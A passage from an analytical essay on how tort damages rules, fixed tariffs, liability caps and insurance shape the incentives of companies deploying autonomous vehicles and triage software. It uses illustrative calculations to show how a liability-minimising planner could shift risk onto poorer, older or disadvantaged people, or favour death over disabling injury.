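The median payment for a death was a quarter of the median for quadriplegia, brain damage or lifelong care. That comparison includes only 32 severe injuries, and some people would consider such an injury as bad as death. The comparison with "significant permanent injury" is better evidence of a price inversion. It includes 668 payments for injuries that rank two steps lower on the scale, and their median was still $76,000 higher than the median for death. The ranges overlap a good deal, however, so many deaths cost more than many permanent injuries.

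These payments come from an unusual group of errors, so the amounts should not be taken as typical of malpractice in general. Death accounts for only 6 percent of the reports, compared with about a third of all payments in *The national practitioner database malpractice study of severity of alleged malpractice injuries* (2022), which covered 2008 to 2018 and included nurses. A sponge left inside a patient is also easier to prove than a missed diagnosis.

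Selection matters even more, because the register contains only claims that ended in payment. A lawyer who works for a third of the award would earn $5,000 from a $15,000 claim over a child's death. That might not cover an expert witness, so the family may never find a lawyer. The deaths in the register are then the ones worth suing over. If half of all wrongful deaths led to payments of $260,000 and the rest to nothing, the average cost of a death would be $130,000. If nine in ten lifelong-care cases led to payments of $1m, their average cost would be $900,000. Expected liability would then differ sevenfold, although recorded payments differ only fourfold. Selection could work the other way for milder injuries, whose victims may be less likely to sue than a bereaved family.

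Nearly 90 percent of the reports were settlements and only 3 percent were court judgments. A settlement reflects the chance of winning as well as the size of the loss. If a family has an 80 percent chance of winning $400,000 over a death, the two sides might settle for about $320,000. A brain-injured patient with a 40 percent chance of winning $2m might settle for $800,000. The injury award would be five times the death award, but the injury settlement would be only two and a half times the death settlement. Settlements are the right figures for a deployer estimating its expected liability, because they are what it would pay, but they are a poor guide to what a court thinks the harm is worth.

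Other gaps in the data could skew the comparison in different directions. Bettis and colleagues could not adjust for state caps on noneconomic damages, which limit some payments. The register omits payments made only on behalf of a hospital, so the full cost of an injury may be higher than the register shows. The patients who died may also have been older than those who survived with permanent injuries, which would explain part of the difference.

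Payments for very young patients show how much survival affects the cost of a claim. ECRI's *Study Characterizes Paid Claims for Catastrophic Medical Malpractice* (2014) summarises an analysis of all the register's paid claims from 2004 to 2010. Payments above $1m were most strongly associated with patients under one year old, with anaesthesia, and with quadriplegia, brain damage or lifelong care. The association with infancy is compatible with low payments for a child's death, because the age group includes both infants who died and infants who survived, and a brain-damaged baby may need more years of care than anyone else.

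Chinese courts can also award less for a death than for a severe injury. In *Causes, Characteristics, and Risk Factors of Medical Damage Liability Disputes*, Zhang and Pu (2026) examined 1,761 malpractice judgments from Chongqing between 2012 and 2024. The average payment was 215,900 yuan in the 654 cases where the patient died and 777,500 yuan in the 20 cases where the patient was left in a persistent vegetative state. Zhang and Pu excluded mediated cases, so settlement bargaining cannot explain the difference. Some of it might arise because courts reduce the payment when the patient's illness was partly responsible, which may be more common when a patient dies.

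An earlier study, *Claims, liabilities, injures and compensation payments of medical malpractice litigation cases*, covered China from 1998 to 2011 and found a smaller gap. The median payment was $13,270 for a death and $23,721 for a serious injury.

Deaths can account for most of the money paid even when a death typically costs less than a severe injury. *Improving surgical quality of care* analysed 8,331 surgical cases and found that the median payment for severe disability was nearly twice that for death. But 57 percent of the patients had died, so deaths still accounted for more than half of all the money paid. A hospital with such a record would save a lot by preventing deaths. The lower payment for death would affect its choices mainly when it could afford only one of two precautions, one that would prevent a death and one that would prevent a disability.

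### The repeat-strike reports from China

After hitting a pedestrian, some drivers in China have allegedly run the person over again on purpose because a death would cost them less than a disability. Geoffrey Sant, an American lawyer, brought this claim to many English-speaking readers in *Driven to Kill*, a 2015 Slate article. He cited a saying that it is better to hit to kill than to hit to injure, and described several cases in which cameras recorded a car repeatedly running over the same victim.

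In China, causing a death can cost less than causing a total disability because of how damages are calculated. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2003, the payment for a death is 20 years of average local income. The payment for total disability is the same sum plus the cost of care, initially for up to 20 years. A victim who lives longer than that can ask for more. If average income is 40,000 yuan a year and care costs 50,000 yuan a year, a death costs 800,000 yuan and a total disability with 20 years of care costs 1.8 million. Funeral costs and payments for distress change these totals somewhat.

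Unlike New York's, the formula sets the cost of a child's death at the full 20 years of income, because it uses average income rather than the victim's own earnings. An elderly person's death still costs less, because the number of years falls by one for each year of age above 60 and is five for anyone aged 75 or over.

Criminal law, by contrast, strongly discourages killing the victim. A driver who causes a death through a traffic offence normally faces up to three years in prison, or three to seven years for fleeing the scene. Intentional killing carries at least ten years in most cases, and at most the death penalty. Hitting the victim again therefore makes financial sense only to a driver who expects the authorities to accept that it was an accident. Sant argued that they sometimes did. In a 2010 case from the city of Xinyi, a driver ran over a small boy several times, and the police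 treated the death as accidental after the driver claimed to have mistaken the boy for a piece of rubbish.

Footage of a car striking someone twice cannot establish the driver's motive, because the driver might have panicked, tried to move the car off the victim, or not known what was under the wheels. The saying Sant quoted shows that people talk about the incentive, which is weaker evidence than a driver admitting to having acted on it. His article also gave no count of such cases, and a handful of videos from a country with hundreds of millions of drivers cannot establish that the practice is common.

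The case of Yao Jiaxin comes closer to documenting a motive. In 2010 Yao, a music student in Xi'an, hit a young woman on an electric bicycle with his car, saw her looking at his number plate and stabbed her to death. He said he had feared that a peasant woman would be hard to deal with. He was executed the following year. The killing shows that a driver may murder a victim to avoid future demands, but Yao did not mention the difference between damages for death and for disability, and he used a knife rather than his car.

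The Chongqing figures cover only what hospitals paid, so they cannot settle whether drivers respond to the lower damages for death. A better test would count repeat strikes before and after a change in those damages, and compare the result with places where the damages stayed the same. If drivers do respond, repeat strikes should become rarer as damages for death rise towards those for disability.

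Even a clear result about drivers would not apply directly to companies. A driver who hits a victim a second time has seconds to decide and must be willing to kill a person lying in the road. A company deploying an autonomous system could choose how heavily to weigh death against injury months earlier, without any particular victim in mind, and prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that it intended to kill.

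## Whose injury costs least, and do fixed damages tables change that?

When courts pay victims for lost wages, a low earner usually costs less to injure than a high earner. In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) gives the example of a driver named John, who hits a pedestrian in a rich neighbourhood and, the next day, another in a poor one. Both times he is driving at 30 mph in the same conditions, and driving slightly slower would have prevented the accident. A court would expect the same care in both places, and Porat found no decision suggesting otherwise. But on average John would pay more for the first accident, because richer pedestrians lose more income.

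Porat calls this a misalignment. Under his alignment principle, the harm a court counts when deciding whether someone was careless is the same harm that person must pay for. Courts break this principle in lost-income cases because they value everyone's life and limbs equally when they set the standard of care, but then award different amounts for them.

Suppose the expected harm is 15 to a high earner and 5 to a low earner, and the court bases its standard on the average, 10. In the rich neighbourhood, drivers take precautions costing up to 10 and then stop, because meeting the standard frees them from liability. In the poor neighbourhood they spend no more than 5, because a driver who takes no care faces expected liability of only 5. Uncertainty about what a court will demand widens the gap, because a driver may spend more than 10 around the rich to be sure of meeting the standard, but still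 has no reason to spend more than 5 around the poor.

One defence of the higher awards is that income measures productivity, which society values. Another is that rich people would pay more to avoid being killed. Porat answers the second with an argument he developed with Avraham Tabbach. The rich would pay more mainly to go on enjoying their wealth, but other people can enjoy it after they die, so society doesn't lose it. This argument applies to deaths but not to injuries. Porat also points out that the current rule would be wrong even if high earners' lives were worth more, because drivers should then spend up to 15 to protect them and the standard requires only 10.

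Coleman (2012), in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, denies that the elements of negligence (duty, breach, harm and causation) are misaligned. He considers them aligned if together they justify giving the victim the power to demand payment. Being richer than another pedestrian is no reason to have that power, so wealth should not affect the standard of care. But a victim who has that power is entitled to get back what the injurer took, including the income her plans depended on. On this view, paying a surgeon and a cleaner different sums for the same hand injury reflects their different losses and doesn't imply that the surgeon's hand is worth more.

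Coleman may be right about what justifies the awards, but he does not dispute that they affect incentives. He accepts that the alignment Porat wants could matter for efficient precautions, and says only that tort law is not flawed for lacking it. A deployer that minimises expected liability would respond to the size of the award in the same way, whatever the court's reasons for it.

### Routes and speeds in two districts

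Suppose a delivery company can send its driverless vans through either of two districts. Each trip carries a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring a pedestrian so seriously that they never work again. The company pays for every injury. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Lost earnings over 20 years | $2.4m | $0.8m |
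| Care and pain | $1m | $1m |
| Damages per injury | $3.4m | $1.8m |
| Expected liability per trip | $3.40 | $1.80 |

If the company makes 10 million trips a year and splits them evenly between the two districts, it can expect five injuries in each and a bill of $26m. If it sends every van through the poorer district, it can still expect ten injuries, all of them there, but the bill falls by $8m to $18m.

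The company would also accept more injuries in total. Suppose the poorer district has worse crossings, so the risk there is 1.5 in 1 million. Sending every van through it would cause 15 injuries and cost $27m, compared with 10 injuries and $34m in the richer district. The planner would still choose the poorer district until the risk there was about 1.9 times the risk in the richer one.

Speed works similarly. Let T be the cost of an hour's driving, v the speed and D the damages for an injury, and suppose the risk per kilometre is kv², where k is a constant. The cost per kilometre is then

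T/v + kDv²

which is lowest when v³ = T/(2kD). The best speed for the company therefore falls as damages rise, in proportion to the cube root of D. If it is 40 km/h in the richer district, it is about 49 km/h in the poorer one, where pedestrians face 53 percent more risk per kilometre.

Both speeds are below a limit of 50 km/h. If a court treated any speed up to the limit as careful enough, the company would owe nothing in either district and would drive at 50 in both. The speeds differ when the company pays regardless of care, or cannot predict which speeds a court will accept.

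### Earnings tables by race and sex

When a child or anyone else without an earnings record is injured, the court has to predict what the person would have earned. Experts use tables of average wages, working years and life expectancy. American courts have traditionally accepted tables that separate men from women and, where available, white people from Black people. In an example from PropertyCasualty360's *It's hard to have a discussion about this* (2022), the estimated lost earnings of a manager who dies are $2,069,865 if he is white and $1,666,297 if he is Black. They differ by about $400,000 because the tables predict a shorter life and working life for a Black man.

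Avraham (2015), in *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient*, imagines a bus company that serves boys' and girls' schools in white and Black neighbourhoods. The company can cut its liability costs by sending its safest buses and best drivers to the white boys and its worst to the Black girls, even if the number of accidents stays the same. Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, argue that damages tables based on race and sex perpetuate existing inequalities and give companies a reason to direct risk towards women and minorities.

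Injuring a woman can cost more than injuring a man, however, because women live longer and so need care for longer. Avraham uses the 2008 life tables to calculate damages for one-year-olds who will each need $2,000 of medical care a year for life. A Black boy would receive $11,000 less than a white boy, but a white girl would receive $9,600 more. In a case like the two-manoeuvre example, where care makes up much of the cost, a female victim could be the more expensive one. She would usually be cheaper where lost wages make up most of the damages.

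Some states have restricted these tables. In Avraham's 2015 survey, Colorado and North Carolina had official life tables based only on age, and South Carolina and Virginia had tables split by sex but not race. But Georgia and Rhode Island guaranteed that courts would admit tables split by both. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008) that it was unconstitutional to reduce damages because Black people have shorter average lives. In a 2015 case, he barred an expert from testifying that a boy was less likely to get a degree because he was Hispanic. Since 2020, section 3361 of California's Civil Code has prohibited courts from reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. In *Valuing black lives*, Yuracko and Avraham argue that the Constitution already forbids race-based tables.

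Removing the tables may not remove the differences. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, Israel does not distinguish by race, gender, origin or religion when it projects the earnings of minors and young adults. But *Disparities on the Basis of Nationality, Ethnicity, and Gender*, a study of Israeli road accident compensation, found that courts tended to predict lower future earnings for Arabs, Mizrahi Jews and women than for Ashkenazi Jewish men with the same occupation and current earnings. A claims program trained on such awards could reproduce the gap without using a table.

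Evidence that companies act on these differences is thin. Avraham cites higher rates of negligent injury in New York hospitals that served more minority patients, and the concentration of polluting sites in poor and minority communities. Both patterns fit his theory, but underfunded hospitals and cheap land could also explain them. He acknowledges that no leaked memo confirms companies choose U.S. locations by comparing liability costs.

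### What a machine can foresee

A company can favour people whose injuries would cost it more only if it knows who they are likely to be. In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996), Kaplow and Shavell argue that measuring each victim's loss accurately cannot improve injurers' behaviour if, when deciding how careful to be, they don't know what harm they might cause.

Suppose half of all potential victims would lose $1m in an accident and half would lose $3m. A precaution costs $1,500 and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. A driver who cannot tell the victims apart expects to pay $2m per accident, whether courts measure every loss exactly or award everyone $2m. Either way, the precaution saves $2,000 in expected liability, so the driver takes it. The money courts spend measuring individual losses therefore has no effect on safety.

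The results change if the driver can tell the victims apart at no cost. With a flat award of $2m, the driver takes the $1,500 precaution for everyone, but with exact awards, only for people who would lose $3m, because for the others it would save just $1,000. Kaplow, in *Information and the aim of adjudication*, counts this as an improvement, since nobody spends $1,500 to prevent $1,000 of harm. He adds that injurers who must pay to learn the exact harm will do so only if the information is likely enough to change what they do.

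Human drivers seldom know much about the people they might hit. Porat adds that precautions are often "sticky": drivers can't realistically adjust their care from street to street, and doctors in a public hospital can't offer completely different care to each patient according to income. Software can make such adjustments easily. In the two-district example, the difference in expected liability is only $1.60 a trip, which is hardly worth a driver's research, but a company that could save $8m a year by changing its routes would pay $100,000 for a map of household incomes.

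A triage program might not need to buy personal data, because patients' records often include their age, occupation and insurer. Suppose two patients each face a 1 in 1,000 chance that a delayed scan will leave them unable to work for 20 years. One earns $200,000 a year and the other $30,000. If we count only lost earnings, an early scan saves the hospital $4,000 in expected liability for the first patient and $600 for the second. A program that minimised this liability would give the early slot to the higher earner unless the other patient's risk was nearly seven times as great.

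Whether foresight improves these choices depends on what the damages measure. If some pedestrians would lose $3m instead of $1m because they are frail and would be hurt worse, a car that recognises them and slows down does what Kaplow and Shavell would want. If the injuries are equally bad and only wages differ, a flat $2m may be closer to the real harm than the exact awards. Measuring wages more precisely would then make the car's choices worse.

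Economists who count lost output as part of the harm would disagree. Avraham concedes that the conventional economic view favours directing accidents towards people whose injuries cost less, and that arguing against this view is "extremely difficult". He replies that directing accidents this way reduces the company's costs by shifting them onto disadvantaged people, and gives the company a reason to spend money identifying them.

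### The helmet problem

Victims also differ in how well they have protected themselves. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) uses the term "crash-optimization algorithm" for how a driverless car decides who or what to hit when a crash is unavoidable. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) considers a car that minimises harm in dollars, using the insurance industry's damage estimates. Given a choice between two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet. In a severe collision, it would hit the car with the better safety rating, and so target people who had paid for safety.

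Suppose a crash causes brain damage in 10 percent of riders with helmets and 30 percent of those without. Suppose also that brain damage costs $10m and the other riders' injuries cost $0.2m each. The average cost of hitting a rider is then $1.18m with a helmet and $3.14m without. Some courts reduce damages for riders without helmets, much as the teenagers' carelessness made them cheaper to hit in Casey's example. Even after a 25 percent reduction, hitting a rider without a helmet would cost about $2.36m, twice as much as hitting a rider with one.

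The rider with the helmet really does suffer less harm on average, so this example involves no price inversion, and more accurate damages would not solve the problem. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, objects that minimising total damage ignores fairness, so one group may consistently benefit at another's expense. Riders would probably keep wearing helmets, since a car would rarely have to choose between two riders and a helmet helps in every other crash. But the same objective could also make a car leave slightly less room whenever it passed a cyclist with a helmet, which would happen far more often.

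The choice can reverse when a death costs less than a disabling injury. Suppose the crash would kill a rider without a helmet but disable a rider wearing one. At the prices in the two-manoeuvre example, the death costs $2m and the disabling injury $10m, so the car hits the rider without the helmet. A helmet lowers the damages for hitting a rider if it turns a disabling injury into a slight one, but raises them if it turns a death into a disabling injury.

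Goodall suggests starting with rules that most people accept, such as preferring injury to death and protecting vulnerable road users first. When those rules do not settle a case, the car would use a measure of safety independent of insurers' standards.

### What fixed tables change

If everyone with the same injury received the same payment, a deployer would gain nothing by looking for cheaper victims. Damages schedules make payments more uniform, but they can also introduce new differences. Until 2022, China's formula for death compensation used one average income for urban residents and another for rural residents. At the 2021 national averages, twenty years' income came to about 948,000 yuan for an urban resident and 379,000 for a rural one. A company paying these sums would accept two and a half times as much risk of killing a rural resident as of killing an urban one.

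The rule became notorious after a 2005 truck accident in Chongqing killed three schoolgirls travelling together. The families of the two with urban registration received about 200,000 yuan each, while the family of He Yuan, who was registered as rural, was offered less than half that. Since May 2022, courts have used the urban average for everyone, but compensation for a death still varies by province because the averages do.

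The whiplash tariff in England and Wales goes further, because its payments don't depend on income. It covers soft-tissue injuries to the neck, back or shoulder that last up to two years. These are the payments for accidents between 31 May 2021 and 30 May 2025. For later accidents, they are about 15 percent higher.

| How long the injury lasts | Payment | Increase from the previous band |
|---|---|---|
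| Up to 3 months | £240 | |
| Over 3 and up to 6 months | £495 | £255 |
| Over 6 and up to 9 months | £840 | £345 |
| Over 9 and up to 12 months | £1,320 | £480 |
| Over 12 and up to 15 months | £2,040 | £720 |
| Over 15 and up to 18 months | £3,005 | £965 |
| Over 18 and up to 24 months | £4,215 | £1,210 |

Someone with a four-month injury would normally receive £495, regardless of their sex, age or how much they exercise. A court can add up to 20 percent in exceptional cases.

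But the tariff covers only pain and lost enjoyment of life, and victims claim lost earnings separately. Suppose a surveyor and a retired person each have a four-month injury. The surveyor loses £6,000 in earnings and the retired person loses none. The tariff gives each of them £495, so their injuries cost £6,495 and £495. If a judge would have awarded each of them £2,000 for pain without the tariff, the totals would have been £8,000 and £2,000. By reducing the part of the award that is the same for both, the tariff makes the surveyor's injury about 13 times as expensive as the retired person's, rather than 4 times.

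The tariff covers people in cars but not motorcyclists, cyclists or pedestrians, who can claim ordinary damages for the same injury. Ordinary damages are usually higher, so a planner that weighted injuries by the damages payable would give more weight to avoiding whiplash to a cyclist than to someone in a car.

The table sets damages by bands of duration. An injury lasting six and a half months costs the same as one lasting eight and a half, so preventing the extra two months of pain saves nothing. But at the edge of a band, a few more days of injury can add hundreds of pounds. Suppose one way of braking would leave two passengers with injuries of three and a half months each, and another would leave one with an injury of three months and the other with six. The first costs £990 and the second £735. A planner that minimizes damages chooses the second, which causes nine months of injury in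 total instead of seven.

Long injuries also cost more per month than short ones. The current rates are £275 for a three-month injury and £4,830 for a two-year injury, so a planner that minimizes damages would injure 17 people for three months each rather than one person for two years. Some people might agree with that choice, but the planner would make it only because of the tariff.

A car can't predict recovery times this precisely, and its uncertainty smooths out the jumps in cost. If an injury seems equally likely to last two months or four, its expected cost is the average of £240 and £495, and a slight change in the odds changes that cost only slightly. The jumps matter more once a medical report has estimated the recovery time. An insurer's claims agent that persuaded claimants to accept three months when the evidence pointed to three and a half would save £255 each time, or £2.55m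 over 10,000 claims.

Smaller steps would reduce these jumps. Italy measures permanent injuries on a 100-point scale, and since March 2025 it has had a national table for those of 10 points or more. For injuries of 1 to 9 points, article 139 of the insurance code makes each point worth more as severity increases, so a 9-point injury costs 20.7 times as much as a 1-point injury. The payment also falls by half a percent for each year of age after ten, so a 70-year-old receives 30 percent less than a ten-year-old with the same injury. A planner using these figures would allow about 43 percent more risk of injuring the older person. As in England, compensation for lost earnings is added to these amounts. The new table does not set a payment for death, so it cannot by itself prevent a death from costing less than a disabling injury.

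## What do caps on liability do to the choice between harms?

A cap affects only the largest payments, which are usually those for the worst injuries. If the damages without a limit would be D and the limit is L, the deployer pays whichever is smaller, so its expected liability is

p × min(D, L)

where p is the probability of having to pay. Once D passes L, making the harm worse costs the deployer nothing more. Suppose the limit is $50m and a failure would do $1bn of damage. An emergency shut-off that reduced the damage to $100m would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, but the deployer would still owe $50m. To save money, it would have to make the failure less likely or bring the damage below $50m.

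Limits differ in what they count towards the total:

| The limit applies to | Example | What costs nothing extra above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noneconomic damages | California's cap for medical negligence | More pain, grief or lost enjoyment of life |
| One claimant's total damages | Virginia's cap for medical malpractice, $2.75m for errors in the year from July 2026 | Any further loss to the same person, including care |
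| One incident | Germany's €10m limit on strict liability for automated vehicles | More victims |
| What the defendant can pay | A company with $5m in assets and insurance | Everything |

According to Sharkey's *Unintended Consequences of Medical Malpractice Damages Caps* (2005), most American states had some kind of cap by then, usually one that applied only to medical malpractice.

### Death and injury under a cap

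Different caps change the damages in the two-manoeuvre example in opposite ways.

| Limit | A: death | B: disabling injury | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | $10m | 5 |
| $0.25m on noneconomic damages | $1m | $8.25m | 8.25 |
| No noneconomic damages at all | $0.75m | $8m | 10.7 |
| $3m on total damages | $2m | $3m | 1.5 |
| $1m on total damages | $1m | $1m | 1 |

The $0.25m cap on noneconomic damages halves the damages for the death, from $2m to $1m. It takes more money off the damages for the injury but reduces them by only 17.5 percent, from $10m to $8.25m, because most of the injury's cost is care and lost income. The planner therefore accepts up to 8.25 times as much risk of death as of injury, instead of five times.

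The cap reduces the amount at stake in each choice. At equal odds, choosing A now saves $7,250 in expected liability instead of $8,000. If B had another advantage worth $7,500 to the deployer, such as less damage to the car, the cap would change the choice from A to B. If the two differ only in legal cost, the choice depends on the ratio of those costs, and the cap makes the inversion worse.

Setting a higher limit for deaths, as California does, helps only a little. If a triage program's errors had caused the two harms instead of a car's, California's 2026 limits would bring damages to $1.4m for the death (with a limit of $650,000) and $8.47m for the injury (with a limit of $470,000), which is still about six times as much.

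A cap on noneconomic damages can have little effect on a survivor's award, as in a San Francisco case that Sharkey describes. In 2003 a jury awarded $70.9m to a nine-year-old boy after a hospital and a clinic failed to diagnose his metabolic disease. The award included $56.3m for future care and education, $14.1m for lost earnings and $500,000 in noneconomic damages. California's cap of $250,000 on noneconomic damages therefore removed less than half a percent of the award. Even with the economic damages counted at their present value, which the jury put at about $8.1m, the cap removed only about 3 percent of the total. Had the boy died, the same cap would have limited his parents' noneconomic damages to $250,000, and they would have had no care costs and probably little lost support to claim in addition.

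Lawyers can respond to such caps by claiming more economic damages, which may be why Sharkey found that the caps had no significant effect on total jury awards. A lawyer for someone who needs decades of care has more room to do this than a lawyer for a dead child's parents.

The $1m total cap removes the inversion by making both harms cheap for the deployer, with an expected liability of $1,000 each. A $1,500 sensor that prevents the 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling injury would save the deployer $10,000 in expected liability without the cap but only $1,000 with it, so the deployer would stop buying the sensor. The planner would also give a death the same weight as a broken pelvis with $1m in damages. The disabled survivor, who has $8m in economic losses alone, would receive only $1m.

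### One disaster or many small accidents

Limits on total liability per incident matter most when a rare failure could hurt many people at once. In the rare-disaster example, design X has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1bn in harm, and design Y has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $0.5m. A $50m limit changes the deployer's choice from Y to X.

| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
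| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected liability, no limit | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected liability, $50m limit | $500 | $5,000 |

The deployer saves $4,500 a year by choosing X, although X does twice as much harm on average. Any limit below $500m leads to the same choice, because the expected liability for X only reaches the other option's $5,000 at $500m. Raising the limit from $50m to $250m would make the expected liability for X five times as large, but X would still be cheaper.

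If 1,000 deployers all chose X and their failures were independent, there would be about one disaster a century. The deployer responsible would pay $50m, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover the other $950m. If they all chose Y, there would be about ten accidents a year, and the deployers would pay for all of them. After years without a disaster, X would look like the safer design.

A per-incident cap can also affect an ordinary choice of which way to swerve. Suppose each person hit would be owed €3m and the cap is €10m. Hitting a car with one person inside costs €3m. Hitting a minibus with eight people costs €10m instead of €24m, so the planner treats it as about three times as bad rather than eight times. Hitting four people costs the same €10m as hitting twenty.

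### Defendants who cannot pay

Even without a legal cap, a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects people who might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000. A utility with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on safety, because it would lose at most its $100m.

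In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and l is the loss. Society wants to minimise

x + p(x)l

but under strict liability, a party with assets y smaller than l minimises

x + p(x)y

if it cares only about average costs. Suppose a failure would do $100m of harm, and spending $1m on testing would cut its chance from 3 percent to 1 percent. The testing prevents $2m of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, a company with $40m in assets saves only 2 percent of $40m, or $0.8m, and skips the test. Under negligence, a company that does the required testing owes nothing, so it saves 3 percent of $40m, or $1.2m, and buys the test. Strict liability works here only if the company has at least $50m, while negligence works from about $33m.

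Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that when care costs money, the ranking can reverse, with strict liability leading to more care than negligence. Victims can't claim money already spent on testing, so testing effectively costs less for a company that expects an accident to take all its assets. Most safety work on software costs money, so negligence's advantage is less certain for deployers than Shavell's model implies.

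Low assets affect the choice between harms in the same way as a total cap. In the two-manoeuvre example, a company with $5m would pay $2m for the death and $5m for the injury, so the ratio falls to 2.5. A company with $1m would pay $1m for either. In the rare-disaster example, a company with $50m would choose X even without a statutory cap. A larger company might limit its liability in the same way by putting its fleet into a subsidiary with few assets, provided that courts did not hold the parent liable.

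Such companies also have little reason to buy enough insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on liability they would never have paid themselves. A person who dislikes risk might buy the cover anyway, but a party that cares only about average costs would not. Lawmakers can require minimum assets or insurance, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses both remedies.

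### What insurers pass on

An insurer that bases premiums on expected claims charges for each harm only up to the policy limit. If the policy pays at most $1m per claim, the insurer of the fleet that faces 10,000 swerves a year expects $10m in claims whether the software chooses A or B, so it has no reason to charge more for one than the other. The deployer still owes any damages above the limit, but that matters only if claimants can collect them.

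*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) cites research that found doctors' insurance policy limits acted as a cap on payments in the vast majority of cases. If the policies of those who deploy autonomous systems work the same way, policy limits could matter more than statutory caps.

Avraham and Porat argue more broadly that insurers often shift losses when they are supposed to reduce them. A smoke alarm prevents fires, which helps everyone. An exclusion hidden in a policy saves the insurer money but prevents no accidents, because customers who don't know about it won't take more care. Their other examples of shifting losses include training doctors to apologise in ways that make patients settle for less, and lobbying for caps on damages.

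Their dashboard-camera example is the closest to autonomous vehicles. A driver with a camera can hand over the recording when the other driver was at fault and otherwise claim the camera wasn't working. The insurer pays less, but the driver may take less care. A driverless car keeps far more detailed records, which are harder to explain away if the law requires the company to preserve them. But an insurer could still reward software for being blameless rather than safe. Suppose one version has ten crashes a year and is at fault in six, while another has twenty and is at fault in three. If the insurer pays only for crashes that are the car's fault, and the injuries are similar, the second version costs half as much to insure.

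Avraham and Porat allow an exception for extreme losses that hit many customers at once, because these could bankrupt the insurer. The exception might cover fleets that share software, since a single faulty update could cause crashes in every city on the same day. An insurer facing that risk would have good reason to demand testing, but less reason if each policy had a low limit for all the claims from one fault.

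Avraham and Porat also make a more speculative claim, that insurers as a group want the world to stay risky because safety reduces demand for insurance. Their evidence includes insurers' opposition to driverless cars. They accept that insurers may have had other motives, and an insurer could sincerely doubt that an early driverless car was safe. The argument about shifting losses assumes only that an insurer wants to pay less.

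### The case for caps

Supporters of caps argue that some activities would be uninsurable without them. An insurer has to hold enough money for its worst case, and if it cannot tell how bad that might be, it may refuse cover. The United States has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957 partly for this reason, although its limit is now about $16bn. Victims may even gain from a cap. A company with $5m in assets, no insurance and unlimited liability can pay them at most $5m. If an insurer agreed to cover the company in full because its liability was capped at $50m, victims could collect up to $50m.

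Insurers, however, can protect themselves without a legal cap by writing a limit into the policy. The deployer is then still liable for damages above that limit. A legal cap also protects the deployer's own assets, which is why X is attractive to a company rich enough to pay for the disaster.

A second argument for caps is that full liability can discourage useful innovation. Suppose a driverless fleet prevents 100 deaths a year that human drivers would have caused, but causes ten others. Under strict liability, the company pays for the ten deaths and earns nothing for the 100 it prevents, except what customers pay extra for a safer ride. If liability makes the service unprofitable and it shuts down, 90 more people die each year. A cap could keep the fleet on the road, but it would also help a fleet that caused more deaths than it prevented, because it applies whether or not the product is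 safer than what it replaces.

The third argument for caps is that juries award very different sums for similar pain. Sharkey reports that noneconomic damages are among the most criticised parts of jury awards, while economic damages are relatively uncontroversial. But a cap leaves differences below the limit unchanged, and it cuts justified awards above the limit along with excessive ones. If inconsistency is the problem, a schedule of awards that rise with severity addresses it more directly.

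Courts have disagreed about whether these reasons justify caps. Federal and state courts upheld California's cap in 1985 because legislators could reasonably have believed that rising insurance costs threatened medical care. The Ohio Supreme Court struck down a $200,000 cap on noneconomic damages in 1991. It found no rational connection between the cap and lower insurance rates, and thought it arbitrary to make the most severely injured patients pay for a benefit to the public. Ohio later passed another cap with higher limits for some severe injuries. Premiums in California did stay down, but Sharkey cites a 2003 federal report suggesting that the state's regulation of insurance rates may have been the main reason.

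### Ceilings in Germany and the European Union

Germany has a liability cap specific to automated driving. The keeper of a vehicle, who is roughly its deployer, is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, and a technical fault is normally no excuse. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, reports that lawmakers doubled the maximum for personal injury caused by an automated driving function to €10m. Under section 12 of the Road Traffic Act, this sum covers everyone killed or injured in one event. If four people would each be owed €5m without the cap, they share €10m, and the keeper would pay no more if the crash injured eight.

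The limit applies only to the keeper's strict liability under that Act. Victims who can prove that the keeper, a remote supervisor or the maker was at fault can claim without limit. A deployer could therefore treat €10m as the most it would have to pay only if it expected nobody to prove fault, for instance because the software's decisions were too hard to explain.

The keeper's insurer usually pays first and then tries to recover the money from the maker. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, recovery is slow and often fails because insurers have limited access to the system's data and cannot prove a specific breach of duty. When it fails, the maker doesn't pay for the resulting harm, even though it chose the weights in the planner's objective.

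Makers face separate product liability rules, which are about to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product and requires member states to ensure that no contract or national law limits a company's liability to the injured person. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules.

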